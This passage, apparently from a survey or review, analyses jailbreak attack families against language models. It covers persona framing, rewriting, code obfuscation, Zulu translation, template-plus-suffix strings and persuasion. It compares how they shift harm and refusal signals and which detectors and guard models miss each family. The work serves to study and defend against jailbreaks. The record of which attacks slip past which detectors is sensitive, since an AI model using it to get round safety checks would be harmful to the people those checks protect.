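| Semantic rewriting | Suppressed | Active |
| Code obfuscation | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The results for Qwen-2.5-7B were similar. The signals also changed once the model started writing. Over the first 32 tokens of the reply, persona and rewritten prompts produced activations much like those of other harmful replies, and both signals were strong. Code obfuscation produced weaker signals. When the activations don't reflect the harm in a rewritten prompt, they may still reflect the harm in the reply, but by then the model has begun to comply.

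The row for rewriting is the most surprising, since the model answers even though the refusal signal is active. In one summary, the paper says that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt, which conflicts with this row. In another passage, it says that they suppress either direction or both, which is closer to the plot.

Some of the contrast between persona framing and rewriting may come from the wording of the prompts. A persona prompt usually contains the original request word for word, so the model can still react to the harmful phrases. A rewritten prompt replaces those phrases and may also ask for something milder. If it does, a weak harm signal would be accurate for the new text and wouldn't mean that the model had missed a harmful request. Comparing the model's replies with the base requests would help to distinguish milder requests from harmful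 ones that the model missed.

Because the study used only one method per family, it also can't show whether the pattern is typical of the family or specific to the method. Another way of rewriting requests might leave the harm signal intact.

### What a mixed sample would show

Suppose a research team accepts these patterns and wants to know whether models still recognise harm when an attack succeeds. For simplicity, an active signal counts as +1 and a suppressed one as −1.

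| Composition | Mean harm signal | Mean refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| 80% persona, 20% rewriting | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| 50% persona, 50% rewriting | 0 | 0 |
| 20% persona, 80% rewriting | −0.6 | +0.6 |

The team would conclude that models recognise harm and answer anyway if most of the prompts used personas, but that models fail to recognise harm if most were rewritten. Balancing the counts doesn't help if the team reports only the pooled means, because in an equal mix both means are zero and describe neither kind of prompt.

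Based on the percentages from Zhao and colleagues, the mix of attack families could change which model looks better. If 80% of the successful prompts were templates and 20% persuasion, Llama 2 would still register harm in 88% of them and Qwen2 in 58%. With the shares swapped and the rates within each family unchanged, the figures would be 53% for Llama 2 and 71% for Qwen2.

Such differences in mix can arise even if both models receive the same prompts, because the calculation includes only the successful ones.

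### Differences within role-play

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) studied a single family in more depth in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They wrote four role-play wrappers, which are fixed texts that surround a request with a persona, a scenario and instructions for the reply. They tested the wrappers on four models with 920 harmful requests from two benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, the models refused 41 to 99% of the plain requests but, averaged over the four wrappers, at most 10% of the wrapped ones.

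For each harmful request, the team wrote a harmless one with the same topic and form. The difference in average activations between the harmful and harmless versions then serves as the signal. If $r$ is this difference without the wrapper and $\delta$ is the difference with it, the share of the signal that survives is roughly

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{|r|^2}.$$

A value near 1 means the wrapper left the signal intact, and a value near 0 means little of the signal remains in the original direction.

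On one of the benchmarks, three models still refused some wrapped requests. For these models, when the wrapper overcame refusal, $\rho$ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 just before the reply. When the model refused despite the wrapper, the value just before the reply was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. This matches the persona pattern above, in which the harm signal is present at the request but has faded by the time the reply begins.

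Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the value at the request is high partly because of the architecture. These models process text from left to right, so text that comes after the request can't change the activations at the request.

The comparison between overcome and surviving refusals has two further weaknesses. First, the team had computed $r$ separately for each group, which put the groups on different scales, so it repeated the analysis with a common reference computed from a separate pool of requests. Second, some groups were tiny. On Llama-3.1-8B, one wrapper overcame refusal for 453 requests on that benchmark and failed for four. The team therefore repeated the comparison using only wrappers with at least 5, 10 or 20 surviving refusals.

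The gap remained in every check. With the common reference and a minimum of ten, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.45 across the three models and two benchmarks. All 18 of the 95% intervals exclude zero, but the checks reuse many of the same requests, so they aren't 18 separate confirmations.

The team also computed the gap for each wrapper before averaging. On Llama, 64 of the 113 surviving refusals came from one wrapper, compared with 393 of the 1,715 overcome refusals. That wrapper had the highest values of $\rho$ in both groups. Weighting each wrapper by its number of requests would have raised the gap in the original analysis from 0.16 to about 0.27, purely because the two groups had different mixes of wrappers.

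Dropping groups smaller than ten removes two of the four wrappers for every model and leaves only one for Gemma. The excluded wrappers are those that nearly always worked, so the check provides the least evidence about the most successful attacks. The fourth model, Qwen3, never refused a wrapped request, so no comparison is possible for it.

Even within this family, attacks may work differently. The team tried to restore refusal by adding back the part of the signal that the wrapper had removed. In Llama, the best setting brought refusal to 100% for all four wrappers. In Qwen3, the best setting raised refusal by 99.2 percentage points for one wrapper and by 0.2 for another. These exploratory tests used the same requests to build the correction and to measure its effect, and they tried only one correction strength on Qwen3. A result for "role-play" could still depend heavily on which wrappers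 a data set contains.

### Could different routes end in the same step?

Most of these differences are compatible with a shared mechanism, because the attack families could weaken the same refusal signal in different ways. A cipher might keep the model from recognizing the harm, while a persona might let the model recognize it but stop that from triggering a refusal. In both cases the refusal signal would be weak when the reply begins, and strengthening it would make the model refuse.

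Several findings support this. Arditi and colleagues found that adding the refusal direction made all 13 models they studied refuse even harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies with the type of harm, while the refusal direction is more similar across types, as one would expect if many kinds of recognition fed into one decision. In measurements by Chua and colleagues, persona framing and code obfuscation both suppressed the refusal signal, but only one of them suppressed the harm signal.

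Rewriting attacks are hard to explain by a weak refusal signal, because rewritten prompts can succeed while the signal is active. The direction used to measure refusal might be responding to something else in these prompts, such as an unusual tone. The decisive step might also come after the first words of the reply. Or there may be more than one refusal signal. Chua and colleagues cite later work that found several refusal directions, including some related to role-play and hypothetical framing. All of these are possible, but researchers need to say beforehand where the shared step is and how to measure it. Otherwise they could relocate it whenever a measurement disagreed, and the claim that attacks share a step would be impossible to refute.

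*HARC* is named after its training method, which teaches a model to activate the harm and refusal signals together. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the success rate of rewriting from 47% to 6% and that of persuasion from 65.5% to 1%, but that of code obfuscation only from 35% to 29%. Chua and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to code prompts barely activating either signal, which leaves the training little to strengthen. The difference could reflect separate mechanisms, but it is also compatible with a shared last step, since that step isn't triggered if the model never registers the harm.

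Much of the other evidence also fits both accounts. Successful prompts resemble harmless ones just before the reply, but Zhao and colleagues note that this may be only because the model is about to answer both. Prompts cluster by attack method in Ball and colleagues' data, but this could reflect differences in wording rather than mechanism. Poor transfer between probes might mean that they learned to recognise attack methods. Even restoring refusal isn't conclusive, since a large enough shift in activations can make a model refuse almost anything. When Chowdhury and colleagues shifted activations to undo the effect of the scenario text, refusals of *harmless* requests rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

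### What a balanced test would have to show

A test could separate the two accounts by using the same base requests for every family, several methods per family, and equal numbers of successful and failed prompts from each. Without the failed prompts, researchers can't tell what made the others succeed.

If all attack families defeat refusal through the same last step, weakening the refusal signal, then within each family the signal should be weaker for successful prompts than for failed ones, and the level that separates the two should be about the same across families. A probe trained on the other families should predict success in a held-out family nearly as well as one trained on that family. Strengthening the signal by the same amount should restore refusal in every family, while the model still answers harmless requests put through the same attacks.

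If an attack family's successful prompts had as strong a refusal signal as its failed ones, that would be evidence against the shared-step account, especially if the result held across several methods and models. Differences in the harm signal alone would not be evidence against the account, because it already allows for them.

Even when every family has the same number of prompts, that number has to be large enough. Ball and colleagues used 20 prompts per method, and even if none of 20 succeeds, the 95% interval for the true rate extends to about 17%. To estimate a share to within 10 percentage points, a team needs about 100 successful prompts per family. The median method in Kirch and colleagues' collection succeeded 4% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, so 100 successes would take about 2,500 attempts. A team that instead cuts every family to the size of the smallest could end up with a dozen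 prompts in each.

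## Whether a defence that works on average works on each family

If attack families leave different traces inside a model, a defence that looks for one kind of trace will probably catch some families and miss others. The most detailed evidence comes from detectors, because researchers can run a detector over thousands of stored prompts and count how many it flags in each family.

### Detection at a fixed rate of false alarms

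A detector gives each prompt a score *s*, and papers often summarise how good the scores are with a number called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(\text{attack}) > s(\text{harmless})\big).$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A family's detection rate is the share of its prompts that score above a threshold, so it depends on the threshold, while AUROC doesn't. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold using limits of 5% and 1% on the false-positive rate, called false-positive budgets.

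A detector can have a high AUROC for a family and still miss most of its prompts. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for the family whose 500 prompts all make the same request, using a template and a string of characters as a suffix, but it caught only 11.4% of them at the 5% budget. Suppose all 500 prompts got exactly the same score and 5.8% of harmless prompts scored higher. The AUROC would be 0.942, but a threshold with only 5% of harmless prompts above it would miss the whole family. The real scores must be almost as close together, because when Tehabsim and colleagues loosened the threshold so that MTK flagged 38 of 500 harmless test prompts instead of 27, detection of the family rose from 11.4% to 100%.

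MTK's detection and false-positive rates also depend on which harmless prompts are used for calibration. With a threshold set on curated instructions, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2, averaged over the families, but it also flagged 23.6% of real users' prompts, almost five times the false-positive budget. Recalibrating on real users' prompts lowered the false-positive rate to 5.4% and mean detection to 57.0%.

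### Twelve families and two averages

The next table shows MTK's detection rates, in percent, at the 5% budget after that recalibration. The last row is calculated from the paper's rates and prompt counts and doesn't appear in the paper itself.

| Attack family | Prompts | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template plus suffix | 500 | 11.4 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 2.6 |
| Translation into Zulu | 500 | 3.4 | 75.2 | 68.8 | 10.8 |
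| Evolved templates | 500 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 10.8 | 74.4 |
| Search-generated strings | 42 or 500 | 42.9 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 92.2 |
| Request split into parts | 500 | 58.4 | 86.2 | 12.4 | 78.8 |
| Prompts found online | 80 | 96.3 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 72.5 |
| Prompts from the JailJudge benchmark | 500 | 54.8 | 87.6 | 55.0 | 51.2 |
| Automated rewriting, first method | 500 | 76.8 | 82.8 | 90.6 | 72.6 |
| Automated rewriting, second method | 50 | 80.0 | 92.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
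| Persuasion, written by GPT-3.5 | 19 | 73.7 | 68.4 | 36.8 | 52.6 |
| Persuasion, written by GPT-4 | 44 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 59.1 | 47.7 |
| Persuasion, written by Llama-2 | 37 | 24.3 | 40.5 | 32.4 | 27.0 |
| *Equal-family mean* | | 57.0 | 74.2 | 60.8 | 55.4 |
| *Pooled rate* | | 51.3 | 74.9 | 61.3 | 55.0 |

On Llama-2, MTK caught 57.0% of prompts when weighting each family equally, but its rates on the 12 families ranged from 3.4% to 96.3%. The pooled rate is lower, at 51.3% (1,680 of 3,272 prompts), because MTK did worse on the larger families. It averaged 49.7% on the six families with 500 prompts each and 64.2% on the six smaller ones, which make up half of the equal-family mean but only 8% of the prompts. Counting the three persuasion variants as one family would change the equal-family mean only to 57.1%.

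On the other three models, the two averages differ by less than a percentage point because the large and small families happen to have similar means. Individual families can still differ widely, as on Mistral, where both averages are about 61% but the rates for individual families range from 10.8% to 100%.

The search-generated family has 42 prompts for Llama-2 and 500 for each of the other models. Tehabsim and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps the public data they reused keeps only strings that worked, and few worked on Llama-2. If so, filtering for success affected this family more on Llama-2 than on the other models. The small sample also makes the detection rate imprecise, since catching 18 of 42 prompts gives a 95% interval of 29% to 58%. It has little effect on the pooled rate, which would fall from 51.3% to 50.3% if the family had 500 prompts and the same detection rate.

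Each column of the table comes from a single random seed, which determines MTK's reference examples and the sample of attack prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the evaluation with 50 seeds. The seed that MTK's developers had configured gave the second-highest mean AUROC for Llama-2 and the highest for the other three models, so these columns are close to the best case. Detection rates for single families varied far more across seeds than the averages did. On Mistral, detection of the template-and-suffix family ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3%, so the 100% in the table is partly luck. In every run on every model, MTK detected less than 20% of the prompts in at least one family of 50 or more prompts.

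### What happens when a detector learns one family

MTK depends on its reference examples because it never judges a prompt by itself. It holds a bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. At each layer of the model, it sorts them by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt and finds the *k* nearest harmless ones. If $m_j$ harmful examples are closer than the *j*-th of these, MTK computes

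$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j,$$

which is the average rank of the *k* harmless examples in the sorted list. It equals (*k* + 1)/2 if no harmful example comes before them, and it grows as harmful examples move in between. An anomaly-detection algorithm then flags prompts whose values across the layers look unusual for a harmless prompt. On three of the four models, prompts from the template-and-suffix family have *fewer* harmful examples nearby than harmless prompts do. The suffix seems to be responsible on the two Llama models. When the team removed it from the version with 850 different requests, detection rose from 11.2% to 93.5% on Llama-2 and from 0.7% to 96.9% on Llama-3.

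The bank contains plain harmful requests and no examples of the twelve families. To test the effect of including one family, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful examples with prompts built like those in the template-and-suffix family, kept these separate from the test prompts, and recalibrated the threshold. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with plain harmful requests. Each cell below gives the detection rate for the template-and-suffix family, then the mean for the other eleven, both in percent and averaged over three banks.

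| Model | Original bank | Control | With the family in the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0 / 61.0 | 0.0 / 55.5 | 70.6 / 56.4 |
| Llama-3 | 0.2 / 78.5 | 0.2 / 78.9 | 100.0 / 72.7 |
| Mistral | 43.8 / 47.2 | 35.7 / 41.7 | 32.4 / 9.5 |
| Vicuna | 1.1 / 56.3 | 0.9 / 55.9 | 100.0 / 49.2 |

With the new bank, MTK on Llama-3 went from missing almost all of the template-and-suffix family to catching all of it, while its mean detection rate on the other eleven families fell by 5.8 points. The mean over all twelve families rose from 72.0% to 75.0%, so a paper that published only this figure would describe a small improvement. But if the other eleven families stay in equal proportions, the new bank catches more attacks overall only when the template-and-suffix family makes up at least 5.5% of all attacks.

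On Llama-2, detection of the other families fell 4.6 points compared with the original bank. It fell even more in the control, which used ordinary replacements, so the new family probably didn't cause the loss. With the same change on Mistral, detection of the target family fell slightly below the control, and the mean for the other families dropped from 41.7% to 9.5%.

All four models are open models from 2023 and 2024 with seven or eight billion parameters, and the detector may not miss the same families on newer models. The simulated attacker submits published prompts without trying to evade the detector. Other researchers have shown that attackers who know a detector can optimise a prompt's internal activations to evade it, so the detection rates here are probably higher than they would be against a determined attacker.

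### Poor averages and complete coverage

Tehabsim and colleagues ran three other detectors that read a model's internals. One compares gradients, which measure how the model's parameters would have to change to make a given reply more likely. Another compares hidden states with refusal-related signals, and the third is a linear probe trained on the examples in MTK's bank. Together with MTK, these gave 16 pairs of detector and model. In 11 of them, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher and a detection rate below 20%. Nine pairs still have such a family when the template-and-suffix family is excluded, and in eight of these the missed families include the Zulu translations. At a 1% budget, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. The team warns against ranking the detectors by these results, because it had to adapt two of them to models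 or settings they weren't made for.

For comparison, the team ran a simple filter that does not use the model's internals. It flags text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. The filter's mean detection rate was 12% to 25%, well below MTK's on every model. But on three of the four models it caught every prompt in the template-and-suffix family, even at the 1% budget, where MTK caught almost none.

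Two other studies found the same split for perplexity filters. In *JailbreakRadar*, the filter cut the success rate of search-generated strings from 57% to 9% and that of Zulu translations from 30% to 4%. It did not change the success rates of the other 14 methods. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a filter with the same threshold on two sets of 100 attack prompts. It blocked all 100 prompts with a machine-generated suffix and none of the 100 written in fluent sentences.

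### Two defences that change places

Which of two defences works better can also depend on the attack family. Alotaibi and Ahmed protected Vicuna-7B with seven defences, one at a time, and attacked each with two automated methods. The first is a genetic search, which recombines sentences from a fixed pool and keeps the combinations that work best. In the second, an attacker model rewrites its prompt based on the target's reply. Both methods adapt to the defence in place. The team ran every test three times on 100 harmful requests, so each success rate below covers 300 attempts.

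| Defence | Genetic search | Rewriting by a model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Voting over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% |
| Four others | 72–75% | 21–24% |

The guard model, a separate classifier that checks both the prompt and the reply, is by far the best defence against the genetic search. The refusal-priming prompt, a fixed instruction that pushes the model towards refusing, does nothing against the genetic search but is the best defence against rewriting.

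The genetic search evaluated a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, and the rewriting attack evaluated 24. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore consider this difference in budget the first explanation wherever rewriting did worse, including the fall from 75% to 7% for the priming prompt. Budget can't explain the guard model's result, because rewriting got through more often with a thirtieth of the evaluations. Of the 64 attempts in which at least one attack got past the guard model, rewriting alone succeeded in 55, the genetic search alone in six and both in three. The team's explanation is that the guard identifies the genetic search's recombined sentences as a jailbreak attempt, while a rewritten request can look harmless.

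There is good evidence that the guard model is weaker against rewriting, but weaker evidence that the priming prompt is better than the guard against it. Both defences faced about 24 evaluations per request, and the priming prompt might not withstand 720. A fair test of the reversal would give both attacks the same budget.

The guard model's 19% is also close to the 22% without any defence, so the guard model may have stopped very little of this attack. Its true benefit is probably somewhat larger than three points, because each search against a defence continued from the prompts that the undefended search had found, which gave the attacker more tries with the guard model than without it.

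If the reported rates held for any mix of the two attacks, the priming prompt would have the lower overall attack success rate only when rewriting made up more than about 86% of attempts. Someone choosing between the two defences would also have to consider harmless requests. The undefended model failed to answer 8% of a set of harmless prompts, compared with 26% with the guard model and 39% with the priming prompt.

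### Equal averages with different gaps

*JailbreakRadar* tests eight defences against 16 of its attack methods. Without a defence, the mean success rate across the methods is 51%. Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta, lowers it to 20%, and Llama-Guard-3, a larger Meta classifier, lowers it to 22%, so the two perform almost equally well on average. These means are calculated from the published rates for each method, with every method weighted equally.

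Prompt-Guard cut seven methods to a success rate of 0% or 1% and lowered eight others by at most eight points. The remaining method, which searches for strings, fell from 57% to 12%. The average reduction was 31 points, but no method had a reduction between 8 and 43 points. Llama-Guard-3's effect is more even across methods. It leaves the best-known persona prompt, which Prompt-Guard stops completely, at 33%, but the highest success rate of any method against it is 41%, compared with 59% against Prompt-Guard. An attacker who knew which classifier was in use and could pick any of the 16 methods would do better against Prompt-Guard.

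The paper's attack categories don't predict these results well. The feedback-based category groups four methods because they all adjust a prompt in response to signals such as gradients or scores. With Prompt-Guard in place, their success rates average about 42% but range from 12% to 59%. The two methods that fine-tune an attacker model also differ, at 0% and 29%.

A better predictor of whether Prompt-Guard stops a method is whether the method starts from an existing jailbreak prompt. All seven methods that it stopped use existing jailbreak prompts, either unchanged or as a starting point, and none of the other nine do. *JailbreakRadar* attributes this to the limited variety of the starting prompts, which gives the resulting prompts a recognisable pattern. Prompt-Guard may also have been trained on similar prompts. In either case, a data set with many prompts of this kind would make Prompt-Guard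 look far better than one without them.

Combining defences could close some of the gaps. With all eight in place, 12 of the 16 attack methods succeed at most 6% of the time. The other four succeed 16% to 36% of the time, and the most successful one splits a request into parts and rewords them. The paper measures only attack success and how many attack prompts get past the defences, so it doesn't show how many harmless requests the combination would block.

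Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often their combined defences refused harmless prompts. All seven defences together cut the success rate of the genetic search to 2%, barely below the 3% for the guard model alone, and refused 83% of the harmless prompts. On a second set of harmless prompts, chosen because models tend to refuse them by mistake, the combination refused 398 of 400.

They also checked whether results for single defences predict how well a combination works. Leaving out the guard model, the genetic search beat each of the other six defences separately on 47% of requests. When they attacked the six together, the success rate was 57%. A team that tested each defence alone and assumed the combination would block every request that any one of them blocked would have overestimated it.

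### Data sets kept out of training

A detector also has to catch attacks that its developers didn't have. Researchers often test detectors on a random held-out part of their data, but the training data usually contains prompts very similar to the test prompts. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) compared this with a stricter test. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B for 168,440 prompts, about a third of them malicious, from 29 public data sets. In the stricter test, they trained on 28 of the data sets and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for each data set.

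With random splits, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998, but it averaged only 0.814 on data sets left out of training. The best of five probe designs reached 0.918 on the left-out data sets. With false positives capped at 1%, the linear probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts with random splits but only 38.9% on left-out data sets, even though David and colleagues reset the threshold for each data set.

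These figures for unseen data cover only seven of the 29 data sets, because neither measure can be computed for the other 22, which contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. This may also explain why the probes did so well on random splits. When most data sets contain only one kind of prompt, a probe can get most answers right by recognising a prompt's source, for instance from its format or topic. The data set is then confounded with the label, just as attack family is confounded with prompt length. David and colleagues similarly conclude that the probes learn a mixture of the user's intent and the surface features of each data set. In an extreme case, all five probe designs wrongly flagged more than 97% of the prompts in a harmless collection of conversations about using software tools.

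Leaving out one data set can still leave its attack family in the training data. For example, the corpus has four collections of direct prompt injections, which are instructions meant to override a model's original ones. When the team left out one collection, the probe could still learn about this type of attack from the other three. A new data set also brings new topics, formats and harmless prompts. The drop therefore measures how much worse the probe does on an unfamiliar source, whether or not the attack method is new.

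### What makes a held-out family new

A family left out of the training data can still closely resemble one that was included. The two rewriting methods in the MTK table both use an attacker model that revises its prompts, and MTK's detection rates for them differ by less than ten points on every model. A detector trained on one would probably also detect the other well. Likewise, holding out one of the three persuasion variants while training on the other two would mainly test whether the detector can detect prompts by a different writer.

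Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, measured this kind of closeness for eleven attack methods on four models. They built a monitor that watches a stream of attack prompts and raises an alarm if the stream doesn't match any known method. For each new prompt *x* and each known method *k*, the monitor measures how far the prompt's activations are from those typical of the method. It then calculates $p_k(x)$, roughly the share of that method's prompts that are at least as far away. A small value is evidence that *x* did not come from method *k*.

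One version of the monitor averages $-\log p_k(x)$ over the last ten prompts, separately for each known method, and takes the smallest result. It raises an alarm when this number stays above a threshold τ for three prompts in a row. Taking the smallest result means that a new method has to look different from *every* known one. Qian and colleagues define its separation as

$$\Delta = \min_k \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_k(x)\big] - \tau,$$

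where the expectation is over prompts from the new method. They prove that if Δ is positive, the monitor will raise the alarm with any chosen probability below 1 if it averages over enough prompts, and that the number sufficient for this guarantee grows with 1/Δ². A method with half the separation needs four times as many prompts.

The experiment held out each of the eleven methods in turn. Each stream switched from a known method to the held-out one halfway through its 1,000 prompts. The monitor raised an alarm after the switch in 45.8% of the streams, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream did so in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method. So in many streams, prompts from the held-out method weren't different enough from the known ones to trigger an alarm.

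Across the eleven methods, separation predicted which ones the monitor would identify as new, with a correlation of 0.98. Part of this correlation is expected, because Qian and colleagues computed separation from the same *p*-values and threshold that the monitor uses. The result is therefore better evidence about this monitor than about novelty in general. Two methods that look alike in one model's activations may look different in another model or to a detector that reads only the text.

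A detector can also catch some attack families that are new to it and miss others. None of the twelve families was in MTK's original bank, yet on Llama-3 it caught more than 95% of the evolved templates and more than 95% of the search-generated strings, but only 0.2% of the template-and-suffix attacks. A detector's good result on one held-out family is therefore weak evidence about its results on others.

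## How to design and report a study by attack family

Most of the work in a study by attack family comes before the model writes any replies. Suppose the publisher has built a defence and wants to know how well it works against role-play, persuasion and encoding. If it runs the defence on whatever prompts it has saved and then splits the results by family, the families will differ in size and in the requests they contain, and many of the prompts will be near-copies. No analysis can fully correct for these problems.

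### Decisions to make before seeing any replies

Researchers should first write down what they want to estimate and which attackers they have in mind, because this determines how to weight the families. They should then label each prompt from its text alone, since labels that depend on the model's replies can hide the effect of a defence. Two people should label a sample independently, without knowing which prompts succeeded.

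*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports a blinded check of this kind on Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect an account with instructions to a language model and try to break into each other's accounts. A program grouped 271,378 distinct attack texts into families by how many short character sequences they shared, with a similarity cutoff of 0.6. An assistant who didn't know the study's questions then compared pairs of texts. Of 130 pairs from the same family, 98% used the same technique. The assistant also compared 30 pairs that the program had put in different families but would have put together with a cutoff of 0.5. In all 30 pairs, the two texts read as edited copies of each other. The families therefore rarely mixed techniques, but some near-copies were counted as separate families.

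In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends registering the harm categories, target detectable rates, sampling strategy and decision criteria before any deployment decision. A study by attack family should also register its family definition, weights and main comparison. Exploring the data afterwards is fine if the researchers disclose it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) fixed their predictions in advance and disclose that they chose one of their groupings after seeing the data.

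### Same requests, and three controls

A study should run each base request through every family, ideally with several methods per family. Chowdhury and colleagues used a similar design within role-play, testing each request with all eight combinations of a wrapper's persona, scenario and closing instructions, from the plain request to the full wrapper. They found that a part with little effect on its own could matter once other parts were present, which they would have missed if they had added each part only to the plain request.

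A full table isn't always affordable. Chang and colleagues used 1,212 benchmark prompts that combine 300 requests with 91 templates, which fills about 4% of the 27,300 possible cells. Because templates and requests recur, the team could still separate their effects for each model by fitting

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the share of replies to request *j* in template *i* that aren't refusals, $\mu$ is the overall level, $a_i$ is the strength of the template, $b_j$ is how readily the model answers the request, and $e_{ij}$ is the remainder. The equation makes it possible to compare templates that were tested with different requests. But the remainder wasn't just noise, because it was much more similar between models built on the same base model than between models built on different ones. Some templates work unusually well with particular requests, and the fitted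 effects can't predict the results for those pairs.

The study also needs the unaltered requests, with as many tries as the altered ones get. Harmless requests should go through the same attacks. If the defence blocks a question about a novel's publication date because the question is in cipher, the defence is detecting ciphers rather than attempts to learn the ending. Chowdhury and colleagues also put their matched harmless requests through all eight combinations.

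Kaur adds a positive control, a model known to be capable of the forbidden behaviour. If the publisher's encoding prompts never work, its model may be resistant, or the encoding program may have a bug. Running the same prompts on a model that readily gives endings away would help to tell which. More generally, suppose an attack procedure succeeds with probability $q_1$ on an unsafe model and $q_0$ on an acceptably safe one. The evidence from one failed attack, in bits, is

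$$\kappa = \left|\log_2 \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|.$$

With $q_1 = 90\%$ and $q_0 = 10\%$, one failed attack multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. With $q_1 = 90\%$ and $q_0 = 85\%$, five independent failures multiply them by only 7.6, because the attack usually works on safe models too.

### Counts that other people can use

For each family, a paper should give the number of base requests, methods, prompts, replies per prompt, unusable replies and successes. Kaur shows why with Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a reference refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate a rate per prompt (1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%) but not a rate per reply, which is closer to what users experience.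 In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

The study should also count independent trials. An expert who sends 100 probes and adapts each one to the previous reply has run one trial by Kaur's definition. Fifty automated rewriting searches count as 50 trials, even if they produced thousands of prompts.

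### Four ways to average the same results

Here is an invented result for the publisher's model:

| Family | Prompts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Persuasion | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| Encoding | 50 | 30 | 60% |

A paper could summarise it with any of these numbers:

| Summary | Value | 95% margin | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate | 6.1% | ±1.3 points | What share of the prompts in this data set succeeds? |
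| Equal-family mean | 24% | ±4.8 points | How often does an attacker succeed who picks one of these families at random? |
| Highest family rate | 60% | ±14 points | How often does an attacker succeed who only uses encoding? |
| Usage mix | 8.5% | ±2.3 points | What share of attacks succeeds if 50% are role-play, 45% persuasion and 5% encoding? |

All four are correct. The margins assume that the prompts are independent, and they come from the standard error of a weighted average,

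$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_f w_f^2\,\frac{r_f(1-r_f)}{n_f}},$$

where $w_f$ is the family's weight, $r_f$ its success rate and $n_f$ its number of prompts. The equal-family mean has a wider margin than the pooled rate because it gives a third of the weight to a family with only 50 prompts.

The equal-family mean also depends on how the publisher divides attacks into families. If the publisher split encoding into two families that each succeed 60% of the time, the mean would rise from 24% to 33% with no change in the replies. The pooled rate would stay at 6.1%.

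Chance can inflate the highest family rate, so the publisher should use half of its base requests to pick the family with the highest rate and the other half to measure that family's rate. Chang and colleagues split each model's replies in the same way when they looked for the prompts that break the model most often.

A usage mix requires data on real attackers, and it can go out of date quickly. Tensor Trust players could read every attack that other players had made on them. Within a week, they reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their own defence, but only 0.72% of those that had failed. The players were competing for points and could see what worked, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary users of a chat model. But if attackers copy successes, the families that work will make up more of the mix. In the invented example, the overall rate would double to about 17% if encoding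 grew from 5% to 20% of attacks and the ratio between the other two families stayed the same.

### What a small family can show

If an attack has a true success rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With no success in 20 attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 14%. (The two-sided 95% interval reaches 17% because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.) With no success in 500 attempts, the bound is about 0.6%. To get the bound below 1%, a team needs 299 attempts without a success in each family for which it wants to make that claim.

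Showing that a defence helps can take thousands of prompts. Kaur calculates that a study needs about 3,679 prompts per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in an attack's success rate from 1% to 0.5%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 340 per group. A study of ordinary size can therefore test whether a defence halves the success rate of an attack that often works, but usually cannot do so for an attack that rarely works.

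### Five hundred prompts that are worth twenty

These calculations assume that each prompt provides new information. Prompts made from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so the fiftieth copy adds less than the first. Statisticians describe the loss with the design effect,

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where *m* is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same template. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

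Suppose the publisher makes 500 role-play prompts by putting 50 requests into each of ten templates, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 500 prompts carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. Ten times as many requests would hardly help, since 5,000 prompts from the same ten templates still have an effective size of about 20. But 500 prompts from 100 templates, with five requests each, have an effective size of 167. The publisher should therefore focus on writing more templates.

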